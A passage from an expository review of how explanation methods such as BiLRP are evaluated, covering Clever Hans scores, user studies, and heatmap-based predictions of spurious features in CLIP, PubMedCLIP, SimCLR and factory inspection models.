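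A baseline that used only the inputs, and no information about the network, did poorly. Hessian × Product did much better, but gave negative scores to some digits that didn't match. BiLRP reduced these errors and had the best result, with its parameter γ set to 0.09.

This test gives stronger evidence than a deletion test because it uses neither a second classifier nor a damaged image. But the researchers could find the best γ because they had the correct answers. For photographs, they used values between 0 and 0.5, depending on the layer, and had no correct answers to confirm the choice. The network may also reach the right count in a different way from the rule. For two digits that don't match, it could add and subtract contributions that cancel out. The test would then count the negative scores as errors, even though they describe the network accurately.

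The task also has to be hard enough that some methods do better than others. The zebra encoder would be too easy, because it is linear and every pair method produces the correct table for it.

A known answer about the input is less conclusive than a known answer about the model. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, studied models that flag inputs unlike their training data, such as photographs of faulty products. People had marked the faults in the test images. The researchers defined

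Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

where explanation accuracy is the cosine between a heatmap and the marked fault. Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was reacting to unintended cues in its handler's expression and posture. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from irrelevant signals.

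The highest Clever Hans score was 76.0, for a model that measures distances in a latent space, tested on toothbrushes. Its detection accuracy was 96.4 out of 100, so the explanation scored only about 20. The model may have recognised faulty brushes by something other than the fault, or the heatmaps may have misrepresented what the model used. The Clever Hans score is calculated as if the heatmaps were correct, so it can't distinguish these cases. In the digit test, the researchers knew the rule, so they could attribute errors to the explanation.

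### Asking people

In the user study that RELAX won, one of the six heatmaps for each image was pure noise, and it got a single vote. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it highlighted whole objects, while the gradient methods highlighted edges. Some disagreed with most of the heatmaps for certain images but had to pick one.

The votes are weak evidence about the encoder, because participants compared the heatmaps with their own view of the image, which they could do without knowing that an encoder existed. For the same photograph and a different encoder, the best answer by that standard would have been the same, although the correct explanation might have changed.

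Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons. A heatmap that people like may only be a justification. Freiesleben and König warn that researchers who choose methods by how convincing the heatmaps look will end up with methods that fit human intuition instead of the model. Someone shown such heatmaps may trust an encoder whose similarity scores depend on the grass in the images.

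They approve of user studies that measure how well people perform a task with the help of an explanation. For similarity, a researcher could show people the heatmap for A and B and ask them which photograph would rank first if the grass disappeared from A. The researcher would score their answers against the encoder's actual ranking, so a convincing but wrong heatmap would lower their scores.

### Predicting failures

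Where there is no ground truth, Freiesleben and König suggest testing how well an explanation serves its purpose. One common purpose is to find a model's flaws before they cause harm. An explanation serves this purpose well if it leads to a correct prediction about the model's errors.

Eberle and colleagues made an early prediction of this kind about the image classifier VGG-16. When they compared pairs of faces at the last layer before the classifier, the similarity depended on a few features, such as the eyes or the nose. At a middle layer, it depended on more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, with 62% accuracy at the middle layer and 19% at the last on a collection with 605 people. The heatmaps led to a correct prediction, but someone might have made it without them, since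 a network's last layers are the most specialised for its original task.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested a prediction based on heatmaps of a factory inspection method. The method compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faultless products, and flags it if the nearest ones are far away. The heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the score came from fine detail in the background, which suggested that a harmless change in fine detail could cause errors. The researchers then switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, which smooths them slightly, and the share of defects the method missed rose from 4% to 26%. When they blurred every image first, so that the method could no longer use fine detail, performance with the new program returned to about its original level.

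They also used BiLRP to examine PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID patients, much of the similarity came from written annotations on the images rather than the lungs. A classifier built on the encoder had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID) of 88.6%. This figure was misleadingly high because the classifier was right about every image from one of the two sources, a US health agency whose images were all taken before the pandemic. On the other source, a collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from many places, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID in 40% of the people who didn't have it.

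The 40% error rate is a rough estimate, based on 10 errors in only 25 images without COVID in that part of the test, with a standard 95% interval of about 23% to 59%. The paper also reports the uneven accuracy first and then uses BiLRP to account for it, so the case is closer to an explanation after the event than to a prediction. But BiLRP didn't need the diagnoses or the sources of the images, so someone could have used it to find the annotations before building a classifier.

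The researchers then examined CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins (which, like SimCLR, learns to give altered copies of a photograph similar representations) and a network trained with labels. For each, they built a classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. In pairs of fish photographs, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people holding the fish. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on all test images, on truck images with an added logo, and on fish images with and without people.

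| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is the more convincing of the two. Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points (18 of 400 images) but barely affected the encoders whose heatmaps had not highlighted it. The errors also fit the heatmaps, since 55% of CLIP's mistakes with the logo added were other trucks labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks.

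For fish, the accuracies alone are weaker evidence. SimCLR fell to 78.6% on images with people, but it did no better on images without them. (Both figures can be below its overall accuracy because the classes are weighted differently in each set.) Barlow Twins gives clearer evidence, scoring 75.6% on images with people and 81.1% on images without them. The errors are again more informative. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins made mistakes on images with people, over 70% of the time they wrongly predicted one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the photographs, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels. CLIP's heatmaps also highlighted people, yet its accuracy on those images fell by only 2.7 points, close to the 2.0 points of the network trained with labels, so a heatmap can reveal a dependence without showing how much it reduces accuracy.

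Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text. With five parts removed, accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 85%. This supports the claim that CLIP's response to text caused the errors. With 20 parts removed, accuracy on both sets was 81.2%, so removing too many parts can destroy useful information.

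In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) searched for such flaws in four medical datasets and corrected them in older image networks and newer vision transformers. The datasets included both real artefacts and controlled ones, which let researchers test for failures while knowing in advance what the explanation should find.

### Flaws passed on to other models

A flaw in a classifier affects one task, but a flaw in an encoder can affect every model that people build on it. The COVID classifier shows how directly this can happen. It was a linear support vector machine, which can compute its score from similarities to the training images:

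score(x) = α₁ f(x) · f(x₁) + α₂ f(x) · f(x₂) + … + θ

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images, and training chooses the weights α and the constant θ. If two X-rays have a high dot product because their annotations are similar, the annotations affect the score.

Relying on such features does not harm every task. The annotations misled the COVID classifier because they differed between the two sources of images, and nearly all the training images without COVID came from one source. CLIP's logo caused errors because it was typical of garbage trucks in the training data. An encoder that responds to text may suit someone looking for photographs of street signs, and Kauffmann and colleagues accept that responding to people is useful for many tasks. Consistent with Goodman's view, whether two things are similar for the wrong reason depends on which kind of similarity matters to the user.

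The flaws also depended on the encoder's training method. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and written words and faces in an image often help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is often enough to recognise another crop. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method is an important source of these flaws, along with the data. Training on more photographs of the same kind might therefore not remove them.

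Someone who finds a flaw in an encoder can repair the encoder itself or correct each model built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder, because otherwise every new task needs its own repair. But removing CLIP's response to text would make it worse at finding street signs, so people who share an encoder need some agreement on its purpose before repairing it.

### What a few pairs leave open

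Studies of pair attribution usually show a handful of examples, but one example can refute a general claim. Eberle and colleagues compared two similar tables of numbers from historical astronomy books. BiLRP showed that VGG-16 matched the tables partly by their borders and did not distinguish the digits, which is enough to show that its similarity doesn't depend on the numbers alone. A network the researchers had built for the purpose matched the right digits.

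They conclude from a single pair that their own network is better for this task. One pair is not enough to show this, since the network could still fail on faded pages or unusual handwriting. Much of the reason to trust the network is that it is designed to count pairs of neighbouring digits and has no direct way to use a border.

Inspecting a few pairs also reveals little about how common a flaw is. If a flaw affects 10% of pairs, someone who inspects five random pairs will miss it 59% of the time, and needs 29 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it. When researchers choose striking pairs for a paper, readers may think the flaw is more common than it is. Counting errors on hundreds of images, as in the truck test, shows how common a flaw is, but someone must first think to test for the logo.

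Some flaws are also hard to see in a heatmap. To keep their heatmaps readable, Kauffmann and colleagues combined pixels into patches and left out scores close to zero, so the heatmap for a similarity that came from thousands of weak matches would look almost empty. A logo or a face is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it, but in the factory photographs, the ordinary heatmaps showed only that the background contributed to the score. The researchers identified fine detail as the cause by dividing the score among coarse and fine patterns as well as among pixels.
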